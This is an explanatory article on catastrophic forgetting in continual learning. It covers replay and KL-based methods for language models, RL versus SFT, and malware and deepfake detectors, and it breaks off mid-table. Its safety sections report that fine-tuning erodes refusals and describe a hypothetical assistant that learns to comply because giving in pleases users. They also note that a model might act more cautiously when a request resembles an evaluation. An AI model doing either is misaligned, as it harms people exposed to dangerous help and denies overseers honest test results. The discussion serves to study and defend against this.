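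A rolling window suits problems where old answers have become wrong or the operator has to delete old data. The window should be longer than the longest expected gap between appearances of any pattern that still matters. If a type of fraud occurs only in December, a six-month window would drop the examples before the next December, while a thirteen-month window would keep them. Attackers can reuse old malware at any time, so no fixed window is certain to be long enough for malware detection. Training on new data alone is reasonable only when the old skills no longer matter, or when old patterns return often enough for the model to keep relearning them.

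## Updating language models

Developers build a language model in two main stages, and an update can repeat either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of tasks, such as following instructions, solving problems and refusing harmful requests.

Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training on new text, for example to add recent knowledge, another language or more code. The main risk is that the model gets worse at predicting the kinds of text it learned from earlier. Fine-tuning usually uses less data and has a narrower goal, and it tends to erode abilities that the new task doesn't use, such as conversation or refusing dangerous requests.

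### Continued pretraining

The learning rate is a problem as soon as pretraining resumes. Developers usually raise it quickly to a peak at the start of pretraining and then lower it along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}\right)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

By the end of a language model's training, the learning rate is often only a tenth of its peak. If training continues at that rate, the model adapts slowly to new text. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, found that developers need to raise the rate again (re-warming) and then lower it (re-decaying). But re-warming causes some forgetting, because larger steps carry the weights farther from their old values. A lower second peak reduces this forgetting but also slows learning.

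Ibrahim and colleagues combined re-warming with replay. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so each old token replaced a new one. With 200 billion tokens in total and 25 per cent replay, for example, a model trains on 150 billion new tokens and 50 billion old ones.

"Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models" reports tests on a model with 405 million parameters, first trained on a mostly English collection. One update used another English collection, with 5 per cent of the training text replayed from the original, and the other used German text with 25 per cent replay. On average, the updated models predicted text and performed on standard benchmarks about as well as models trained from scratch on all the old and new text, and they needed much less computation. A model with 10 billion parameters gave the same result for the English update. Each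 comparison covers only one update, so the tests don't show whether small losses build up over ten or twenty.

An alternative schedule avoids repeated re-warming. The developer keeps the learning rate constant and saves the weights, then lowers the rate on a copy to produce a version for release. The next update starts from the saved weights. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar approach at the Chinese company DeepSeek, which continued pretraining its V2 model from weights saved before the rate fell, using six trillion tokens with 30 per cent replay. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

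### How much old text an update needs

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how forgetting depends on the amount of replay. They call their updates fine-tuning, but the models kept the pretraining task of predicting the next token. The researchers trained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on text from 12 domains, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text. Across 1,500 runs, the following formula closely predicted the rise in loss on the original pretraining text:

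$$\text{rise in old loss} = \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

D is the number of distinct new tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of old text in the training mixture. The other letters are constants that differ by domain. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size. In the formula, replaying old text has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bp.

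For scientific papers from arXiv, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. With 1 per cent replay of old text (p = 0.01), 1 + Bp is 6.4, so the replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger would. The table applies the formula to a model with 109 million parameters trained on 30 million new tokens.

| New text | Rise in old loss, no replay | Rise with 1% replay | Equivalent increase in model size |
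|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.92 | 0.09 | 92 times |
| arXiv papers | 0.36 | 0.14 | 6.4 times |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.12 | 0.09 | 3.9 times |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.92 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 60 per cent on average (a geometric mean), and a rise of 0.09 means a fall of about 9 per cent. Replay helped most when the model was retrained on mathematics, which differs a lot from the original training text. Wikipedia resembles that text, so retraining on it caused less forgetting.

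Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1 per cent replay is enough to prevent forgetting, but their formula supports a slightly weaker claim. For the small model in the table, 1 per cent replay removes about 90 per cent of the rise for mathematics, 62 per cent for arXiv and 30 per cent for Wikipedia. The constant E stays at 0.05 or 0.06 however much old text the developer adds. This much replay had little effect on how well the models learned the new text, and it sometimes helped when new text was scarce.

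These results apply to a developer who stops training when the model best predicts held-out new text. Loss on the old text kept rising after that point.

The 1 per cent rule also comes from updates thousands of times smaller than those of Ibrahim and colleagues. If the arXiv formula held for 200 billion new tokens, far outside the tested range, the part of the rise that depends on new data would be 14 times larger than with 30 million. That may be one reason large updates have used 5 to 30 per cent replay or more.

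### Learning from given answers or from the model's own

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given answer to a question. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and a program scores them. One common RL algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question and compares each score with the group's average. If 16 of 64 answers are correct and score 1, and the other 48 score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it.

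In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

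To allow for differences in how much each method learned, the researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best results at each level of skill on the new task. As that skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the SFT test on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

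GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might explain why it forgets less. It trains on answers from the current version of the model (on-policy training), and it also learns from wrong answers. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested an on-policy method that used only correct answers, and a method that learned from both right and wrong answers written in advance. The on-policy method forgot about as little as GRPO, while the other forgot about as much as SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own current answers.

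### KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers. They measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old version gives answer y the probability p(y) and the new version gives it q(y), the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This measure of the difference between the two versions is zero if they give every answer the same probability, and large if the new version rarely gives answers that the old one gave often. Suppose a model asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 answers 11 or 13, which are correct, or 15, which is not. The table shows three updates that each raise its accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent.

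| Version | 11 | 13 | 15 | Divergence from old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Keeps the old balance of 11 and 13 | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Almost always answers 11 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.90 |
| Almost always answers 13 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

SFT can produce any of these updates, depending on which answers the training data contain. If the data came from another model that usually answered 13, SFT would change the probabilities a lot without improving accuracy. In RL, the model generates 11 three times as often as 13, so training reinforces 11 more and tends to keep the two probabilities near their old ratio.

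The mathematics behind this is short. Let p(correct) be the old probability of a correct answer, 0.8 in the example, and let p* be the old distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. For any new distribution q that contains only correct answers,

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{*}) - \ln p(\text{correct})$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals p*. In the example, q is then 75 per cent for 11 and 25 per cent for 13. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with right-or-wrong scores ends at the closest fully correct solution, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof also uses the divergence from the new version to the old, while the divergence from the old version to the new best predicted forgetting in their experiments.

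They tested that prediction with a small network that had learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The divergence on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, and a simple curve explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, a similar curve explained 71 per cent.

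Measures of weight change did worse in the digit test. Even weighting each change by its Fisher information, the quantity that EWC penalizes, explained only 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would minimize the divergence and used them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with RL, so SFT need not cause much forgetting if the labels are well chosen.

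### A weaker link in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows each model's gain on the task it was trained on and its average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

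| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

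SFT learned more than RL on the instruction task, which may partly explain why it also forgot more. The same explanation can't account for the Countdown results, where RL learned far more than SFT and forgot nothing on average.

However, the divergence predicted forgetting much less well than in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Across 18 trained versions of two small models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

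Chen and colleagues' correlation combines three very different tasks and measures how well a straight line fits, while Shenfeld and colleagues fitted curves and got their strongest result on a single toy task. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Their estimates range from 0.4 to 1,255, with much larger values for Countdown than for the other tasks. A whole answer's divergence tends to grow with its length, so comparing values across tasks can be misleading. In one model, RL on Countdown produced a divergence of 71 and no forgetting, while SFT on instructions produced a divergence of 61 and a 26-point drop.

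Comparisons within a single task remove this problem. In these comparisons, low divergence reliably separated RL from SFT, but it didn't reliably rank two kinds of SFT. RL had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task. Chen and colleagues trained each model with SFT on correct answers it had generated before training began, and also with SFT on another model's answers. In four of the six cases, the version with the larger divergence forgot less.

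Training on the model's own earlier answers also caused severe forgetting in several cases, with drops of up to 35 points. This is surprising, because removing the wrong answers from the model's old distribution gives the correct distribution closest to it. A likely reason is that the training set contained at most five answers per question. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so SFT pushes the model towards a few particular wordings rather than its full range of correct answers. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model learned as much as it did from ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. This needs less computation than generating new answers at every training step.

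### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that SFT and RL minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT minimizes KL(target‖model), which is large if the model gives little probability to an answer in the training data. RL with a penalty for moving away from the old model minimizes KL(model‖target), which is large if the model often gives answers that score badly. SFT therefore has to cover every answer in the data, while RL can settle on some good answers and ignore others.

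Chen and colleagues used bell curves to represent a model and tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) is more likely than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make it lose old skills. When the model was a single curve that had to move from an old skill to a new one, RL forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old skill while SFT lost 0.64. When the model had a separate curve for each skill, SFT lost 0.12 and RL almost nothing, because RL could move the new curve and leave the old one in place. They consider the second case closer to a real language model. But when they placed the new skill farther away, RL also began to forget.

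RL also has trouble teaching a model anything it can't already do occasionally. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 answers has a 0.6 per cent chance of containing a correct one. When every answer scores zero, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so RL is a poor way to teach a model about last month's events. To add new facts, a developer usually has to train on text that contains them and protect the old skills by other means, such as replay.

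### Self-generated replay and self-distillation

Replay requires old text, and many companies that release a model's weights don't release its training data. Marek and colleagues replace the missing text with text from the model itself:

1. They freeze a copy of the model before the update.
2. They have the copy generate text, giving it only the marker that normally opens a document.
3. At each training step, the updated model learns from new examples. The program also compares its predictions with the frozen copy's predictions on the generated text.
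4. The training objective penalizes any difference between them:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{frozen copy}\,\|\,\text{updated model})$$

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own earlier version. Unlike Learning without Forgetting, this method compares the two versions on generated text, which can cover subjects that the new data leave out.

In a toy test, a small model learned addition, then reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed when it trained only on new ones, but did not drop when training also replayed examples generated by its earlier version.

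In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Without protection, the model got worse on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The divergence penalty prevented almost all of this decline, and it worked equally well with the model's own text and with training text from a different model, OLMo 3.

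When the researchers instead used the OLMo text for ordinary replay, training the Llama model to predict the text's next tokens, the model forgot more than with no replay at all. They suggest that the unfamiliar text was one more thing to learn. The divergence penalty avoids this because it trains the model only to keep its existing predictions. Developers without the original data should therefore be careful about substituting someone else's.

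Replay also makes updates faster, because it let the researchers use a high learning rate without much forgetting. But it can't increase how much a model can store. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store two to four bits per parameter. At that rate, the small models in their English and Spanish tests could hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

Generated text can miss rare skills, just as a small random store of old examples can. The Llama samples that Marek and colleagues show are the openings of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a computer program. None shows the model refusing a dangerous request, and the benchmarks in the Verilog test didn't measure refusals. A developer who wants the model to keep refusing such requests would probably have to add some to the replay data.

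### Lost skills and hidden skills

A model can score badly on an old task even if it still has the skill. Researchers call this spurious forgetting. For example, a model trained to answer every question with a single number might do the same on a writing test and fail. The right prompt or a little retraining could restore its writing, whereas a model that had lost the skill would have to learn it again.

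Lambert describes an experiment that trained a model to follow directions through city streets using absolute directions, such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Before this training, the model chose 80.8 per cent of its steps correctly in the test. RL raised the figure to 91.8 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 1.3 per cent. Lambert concludes that SFT destroyed the model's spatial reasoning. But a model that kept answering "north" when the test required "left" would also score close to zero, so the score alone doesn't show whether the reasoning was gone.

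In a conversation test by Chen and colleagues, judges compared each model's replies with GPT-4's. The Llama model's replies won 41.6 per cent of the time before training, never after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, and 42 per cent of the time after reinforcement learning. The fall to exactly zero suggests that the model had stopped replying in a suitable form, though it may have lost other abilities as well.

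Shenfeld and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by examining the models' internal representations. They gave each model random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether it still represented the same paragraphs as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change from the original, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This suggests that SFT changed more than the style of the answers, but a changed representation can still contain the old information.

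Chen and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which a little retraining revived forgotten behaviour, and a third in which carefully chosen prompts recovered lost abilities. Such easy recovery may help a developer repair a lost language skill, but it may also let somebody else undo the training that stopped a model from giving dangerous instructions.

Some losses reverse without any training on the old task, as happened in one model fine-tuned with *evolution strategies*, a method that doesn't use gradients. At each step, the program makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on the new task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored best. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), written by the developers of one such method, reports that a model training on Countdown lost eight points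 of accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning over the first 300 steps, but had returned to about its original level by the end of training. As with the stability gap, a developer's estimate of the damage depends on when they test.

Not every loss recovered. With 30 copies per step, average accuracy on old tasks ended about five points lower. The developers attribute this to noise in weights that don't affect the new task. Training doesn't correct these changes, so they accumulate as a random walk. With 256 copies, much of the noise averaged out and the loss nearly disappeared, but each step needed more than eight times as much computation. A cheaper remedy pulls the weights a little towards their original values after every step:

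$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\left(\theta - \theta_{\text{original}}\right)$$

The method reduced the average loss to near zero with 30 copies and added only 1 to 2 per cent to the running time. It resembles the plain penalty on weight changes, but much of the weight change here was unnecessary, so the method could remove it without hurting the new skill.

These experiments also weaken the case for using divergence on the new task as a general predictor of forgetting. After training on Countdown, GRPO diverged much more on that task than evolution strategies did, but forgot less on average. Divergence measured on the old tasks matched the amount of forgetting better. Cognizant also reports that GRPO forgot a great deal in some settings, including a large drop in mathematics performance after training on logical reasoning. The results come from a company promoting its own method, but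 they are a reason to test an RL update on old tasks instead of assuming it is safe.

### Losing safety training

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the training data are harmless, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues looked for the harmless examples that weaken it most.

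If a model is retrained on a set of cooking questions, the data contains no dangerous requests, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses them. Every example also shows the model giving the user what they asked for, so training may make it more compliant in general.

Chen and colleagues included safety tests among the old tasks they used to measure forgetting, because fine-tuning often damages safety behaviour. They argue that RL and other on-policy methods could help preserve it. However, their main results average the safety scores with scores for mathematics, knowledge and other tasks. After SFT on instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores fell by an average of 5.6 points across five tests, which could mean a small loss on each test, or a loss of 28 points on one safety test and none on the others. A developer needs a separate score for refusals, ideally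 with a count of negative flips.

On-policy training protects refusals only if the scoring does not penalize them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object, many with good reason, when it refuses to help with a security test. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that giving in usually pleases people, and it begins to refuse less often. Its training data are all on-policy because they consist of its own replies, but the score rewards agreement, so training discourages refusals.

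Replay can help protect refusals if it includes dangerous requests and the old version's refusals of them. The developer would also need to include similar requests that the model should answer. Otherwise the update could teach the model to refuse harmless questions about chemistry or computer security.

### Evaluations that expire

Developers and government institutes test a fixed version of a model, so their results can go out of date once its weights change. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that the most advanced models were still some way from learning continuously while in use, but its argument also applies to frequent, separate updates. Outsiders often know little about how many updates a company makes. If a company tests a model thoroughly in January and updates it every week, by June its users have a version more than 20 updates newer than the one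 tested.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and each daily update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. The developer would need tens of thousands of test requests to detect such a small change reliably. After 180 days, the model would refuse only 81 per cent. The developer could detect that decline with a few hundred requests by comparing the current model with the version that evaluators originally tested.

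The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may move from its tested version before it has to be retested. KL divergence is an obvious way to measure that distance because it requires only a set of prompts and both versions of the model. But evidence from Chen and colleagues and from Cognizant suggests that low divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that old skills are intact. An average over ordinary prompts could also miss a change in how the model handles a few dangerous ones. A large divergence is therefore a good reason to repeat the tests early, but they are still worth running when the divergence is small.

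The initiative also suggests logging what each update taught the model, and separating the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour from those that learn during use. Another idea is to monitor the internal features that produce refusals, which might reveal damage before the model's answers change, but the methods for tracking such features through training aren't mature yet.

If a model learns from everything it receives, more frequent testing may teach it to behave more cautiously when a request looks like part of an evaluation. To prevent this, a developer can run the tests on a frozen copy of each version and keep the requests and replies out of all later training data.

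## Malware and deepfake detectors updated in sequence

Most experiments on language models cover one or a few updates. Researchers have trained malware and deepfake detectors on longer series of real files or images, in the order they appeared, which is closer to how deployed systems are routinely updated. The average loss from training on new data alone ranged from about three percentage points for Windows malware to more than fifty for fake faces.

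### A year of Windows files

For their main malware experiments in 2022, Rahman and colleagues used EMBER, a public dataset of features from Windows programs. They split the labelled files from 2018 into twelve monthly batches and trained a network with four hidden layers to classify files as malicious or benign. In a separate test, they trained the network to identify the family of each malicious file, starting with 50 families and adding five at a time until there were 100. The table shows the average accuracy over all the steps in each test, with accuracy at each step measured on every month or family so far.

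| Training method | Malicious or benign | Naming the family |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 93.1% | 26.6% |
| EWC | 92.8% | 8.4% |
| Online EWC | 93.1% | 9.0% |
| SI | 93.0% | 27.3% |
| LwF | 93.2% | 11.9% |
| Generative replay | 93.2% | 26.9% |
| Brain-inspired replay | 93.4% | 26.7% |
| Experience replay | 75.9% | 28.0% |
| A-GEM | 77.5% | 28.0% |
| iCaRL | not applicable | 62.8% |
| Joint training | 95.9% | 87.7% |

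Two other versions of generative replay did about as well as the one shown. Brain-inspired replay, which generates synthetic internal network activity instead of synthetic files, was the best method for the yes-or-no detector, but it closed only about a tenth of the gap between naive fine-tuning and joint training.

The 2.8-point gap means that the naively updated detector made about two-thirds more mistakes (6.9 per cent against 4.1). The average gives little weight to long-term forgetting. If every month counts equally, the December version's score on January's files makes up only 1/144 of the total, so completely losing the ability to classify those files by the end of the year would lower the average by about 0.7 points. Versions' scores on the month they have just learned make up about a quarter of the total.

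In the family-naming test, EWC averaged 8.4 per cent over eleven steps, about what a network would get if it did well on the first 50 families and scored almost zero after every later update. It apparently forgot the old families and also failed to learn the new ones, which suggests that its settings were poorly chosen. iCaRL, which stores real examples of each family, was the only method well above naive fine-tuning. On a smaller Android dataset with 18 families, it reached 96.2 per cent, compared with 99.0 for joint training. Rahman and colleagues suggest that iCaRL's fixed store became too small for 100 families.

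They attribute the poor results mainly to the data. Researchers often test continual learning on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, whereas malware families overlap in complicated ways and the features of a working program must be consistent with one another. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the data as the cause.

### Why experience replay did so badly

Experience replay, which trains on new files together with a store of old ones, scored 17 points below training on new files alone. Rahman and colleagues describe the store as "very small" but don't give its size or explain the result. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since a network that repeatedly sees the same few files can memorize them.

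Later results make it unlikely that the store was too small. In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) tested experience replay on the same Windows dataset with stores of different sizes. Accuracy fell as the store grew, from 80.6 per cent with 1,000 files to 73.5 with 10,000 and about 70 with 100,000 or more. Simply mixing randomly chosen old files into the training data gave 93.6 per cent with 1,000 files and 96.0 with 400,000.

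In the Android test, experience replay was between 40 and 49 per cent accurate. A detector that called every app benign would have been about 89 per cent accurate, because about 89 per cent of the apps were benign. Experience replay also did badly at naming Windows malware families from the full list, with 28.2 per cent accuracy from 20,000 stored files, compared with 84.6 per cent for random replay of 20,000 files. It did well only in the task-incremental test, where the network chose among five families at a time.

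The most likely cause is therefore a fault or an unsuitable setting in how these programs trained on the stored files. A-GEM also uses a store and failed in much the same way, so it may have the same problem, but neither paper identifies it. An operator can check for such faults by giving a replay program the whole archive as its store. If the program has no such fault, its accuracy should be close to that of joint training.

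### Replaying part of the archive

In a second set of experiments in 2022, Rahman and colleagues kept all the old files and replayed a random share of them in each update. They also stopped each round of training once it no longer improved the detector, which may be why joint training scored slightly higher than before.

| Share of old files replayed | Average accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
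|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 93.9% | 26% |
| 5% | 94.5% | 44% |
| 10% | 94.7% | 50% |
| 20% | 95.0% | 59% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 71% |
| All (joint training) | 96.4% | 100% |

Replaying 20 per cent of the old files halved the training time, and replaying 50 per cent cut it by about a third. Replaying even 1 per cent worked better than any of the continual-learning methods in the first set of tests. Rahman and colleagues say this is because the archive soon becomes much larger than a month's new data, so 1 per cent of it is a significant part of the training set. But the monthly file counts in *MADAR* suggest that this part was still small. By December the archive held about 650,000 files, so replaying 1 per cent meant combining roughly 6,500 old files with 100,000 new ones. The replayed files never amounted to more than about 8 per cent of the new ones in any month.

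Replaying a few old files therefore closed much of the gap with joint training, but replaying half the archive still left the detector one point behind.

### Updates with four million files a month

Sanders and Harang, with support from the security company Sophos, ran a similar comparison on far more data. Each of their twelve months had about four million training files, about five times as many as EMBER's whole year. They trained a detector with five hidden layers on the first five months, updated it on each of the next four in turn, and kept the last three to test how it handled later files.

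They scored each version by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. After four naive updates, the detector did worse on the older months than a detector trained from scratch on all nine months.

A plain penalty on weight changes reduced both forgetting and learning, and no penalty strength came close to full retraining on both old and new files. EWC was only slightly better. Sanders and Harang suspect that its approximations become less accurate in large networks. They also tried training a separate network on each month and averaging the networks' predictions. This took as much training as naive fine-tuning but gave much worse results.

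Replay did better than any of these, but its benefit depended on how many files each training pass included. The researchers first kept each pass at four million files, so with equal shares of old and new data the detector saw only two million of the month's new files per pass. When they instead added four million old files to the four million new ones, training took twice as long and the results improved greatly. Adding EWC to this larger update brought the detector very close to the fully retrained one, though it took some extra time to estimate which weights mattered.

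Full retraining on nine months of data processes 36 million files per pass, while the combined method processed eight million, less than a quarter as many. This advantage grows as the archive grows, but the experiment doesn't show whether eight million files per pass would still be enough after several years.

The researchers present their results as graphs of AUC, which can miss a serious loss in an antivirus product. If the operator tolerates a false alarm on at most one benign file in a thousand, only a thousandth of the area that AUC measures lies in the usable range. In that range, the detector could go from catching 90 per cent of malware to catching none, and its AUC might fall by only 0.0009. Detectors with nearly equal AUC therefore still need to be compared at a fixed false-alarm rate.

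### Choosing typical and unusual files

Random replay ignores how varied malware is. When Rahman and colleagues examined EMBER before designing *MADAR*, they found about 2,900 families. Of the 913 that appeared in January, 551 appeared again in February, alongside 425 others. Many families also formed several separate clusters, so a few typical examples wouldn't represent them well.

MADAR therefore chooses old malware family by family. In its proportional version, the number of places for family f is

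$$B_f = \frac{|X_f|}{|X_{\text{mal}}|}\,\beta_M$$

where |X_f| is the number of stored files in the family, |X_mal| is the number of stored malicious files, and β_M is the number of places for malware. If the whole family fits into its places, the program replays all of it. Otherwise it fills half the places with typical files and half with outliers.

The program finds the outliers with an isolation forest, which is a set of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly divides the files by comparing a randomly chosen feature with a random threshold. An unusual file tends to end up alone after fewer divisions than a file with many close neighbours. Rahman and colleagues set the forest to treat 10 per cent of each family as outliers.

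Suppose there are 5,000 replay places for malware and one family makes up 2 per cent of the malicious files, so it gets 100 places. If the family has 8,000 files, the forest marks 800 as outliers, and the program picks 50 of those and 50 of the other 7,200. Each outlier is then nine times as likely to be replayed as each typical file.

Another version of MADAR gets similar results with less computation by running the forest on the 128 outputs of one of the detector's hidden layers instead of on thousands of raw features. The table compares random replay with the proportional version of MADAR that uses raw features. Both were tested on EMBER and on about 758,000 Android apps from 2008 to 2016, which the researchers divided into nine yearly updates.

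| Old files replayed per update | Windows, random | Windows, MADAR | Android, random | Android, MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 200,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 97.0% |

For comparison, naive fine-tuning reached 93.1 per cent on Windows files and 94.4 on Android apps, and joint training reached 96.4 and 97.3.

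Rahman and colleagues emphasize that MADAR, replaying 50,000 Android apps, came within 0.4 points of joint training on 680,000. Random replay of 50,000 apps did equally well, so that result shows the value of replay in general. MADAR's selection helped more when fewer apps were replayed. With 1,000 apps, it closed about half of the gap between naive and joint training, while random replay closed about a third.

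The comparison of 50,000 with 680,000 also overstates the saving in two ways. First, each update trains on that year's new apps as well as the 50,000 old ones. If each year added the same number of apps, the last update would process about 125,000, or a bit less than a fifth of the full set. Second, MADAR picks its old files from an archive that keeps everything, so it reduces training but not storage.

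A fixed number of replayed files covers most or all of the archive at first. With room for 200,000 files, the Windows detector could replay every old file until at least April. Its first four results, which make up a third of the average, therefore effectively reflect joint training. The last few updates would better show how the method performs once the archive is much larger than the replay set.

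### Rare families and the choice of average

Allocating places in proportion to family size leaves little room for rare malware. A family that makes up one in 10,000 malicious files would get half a place out of 5,000. A uniform version of MADAR gives every family the same number of places, which usually worked better when the task was to name families. With 20,000 Windows files, it reached 85.8 per cent, compared with 84.0 for the proportional version and 86.5 for joint training.

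When each update replayed 10,000 Windows files, the uniform version of the yes-or-no detector scored 94.0 per cent, against 94.7 for the proportional version. Rahman and colleagues explain that small families use up places while adding little to the detector's coverage of malware. This is a good reason to prefer proportional places if every file matters equally and future malware resembles the archive. But losing the ability to detect a rare family barely changes average accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which version better retains that ability.

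The small overall loss from naive updating should be read with the same caution, because it can mask negative flips like those in Ghiani and colleagues' Android detectors.

### Eleven generators of fake faces

Deepfake detectors forgot far more. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) arranged 11 collections of fake faces by release date, from January 2019 to September 2023. The first four came mainly from face-swapping and other video alterations. The later ones contained faces made by image generators, ending with Stable Diffusion. The detector, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs, learned to label each face real or fake.

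Joint training kept average accuracy near 99 per cent throughout. With naive fine-tuning, it fell to 46.6 per cent after the fifth generator, VQGAN, and recovered only modestly.

A score below 50 per cent suggests that the detector was making a consistent mistake. Real faces made up about 17, 41, 13 and 51 per cent of the first four test sets, so a detector that labelled every image in them as real but got the fifth set completely right would average 44 per cent over the five. The reported figure therefore fits a detector that recognized VQGAN's faces but labelled nearly all the older fakes as real. The fifth set also reuses the real test images from the first four, so a detector that did well on it must have labelled most of those images as real.

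The researchers tested six continual-learning methods. EWC lost much of its accuracy. Two replay methods, DER++ and GradMatch, each stored 3,000 images and ended at about 88 per cent accuracy. DER++ also saves the network's old outputs, while GradMatch picks stored images whose combined gradient is close to that of a larger sample.

SOYO was the most accurate method, at about 93 per cent. It freezes the pretrained network and learns a separate prompt for each generator. Each prompt is a short list of numbers that the network processes along with the image. For each new image, SOYO picks the prompt for the generator whose training images are most similar. Two similar methods, S-Prompts and PINA, were less accurate.

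SOYO, DER++ and GradMatch forgot much less than naive fine-tuning. However, the best method reached 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for joint training, so it made about seven times as many mistakes.

### Unequal losses

The detector also lost more performance on some groups of people than on others. The images in Das and colleagues' dataset have labels for apparent age, gender and skin tone, and the researchers used these labels only for testing. They compared groups on four measures: how often the detector called an image fake, how many fakes it caught, how many fakes it caught together with how many real images it wrongly flagged, and its overall accuracy.

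The table shows results for the first generator after the detector was trained on all 11. The first three columns show the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the groups for which the detector was most and least accurate. The last column shows how far, on average, the share of fakes caught in each of ten skin-tone groups was from the overall share.

| Training method | Accuracy gap, gender | Accuracy gap, age | Accuracy gap, skin tone | Difference in fakes caught, skin tone |
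|---|---|---|---|---|
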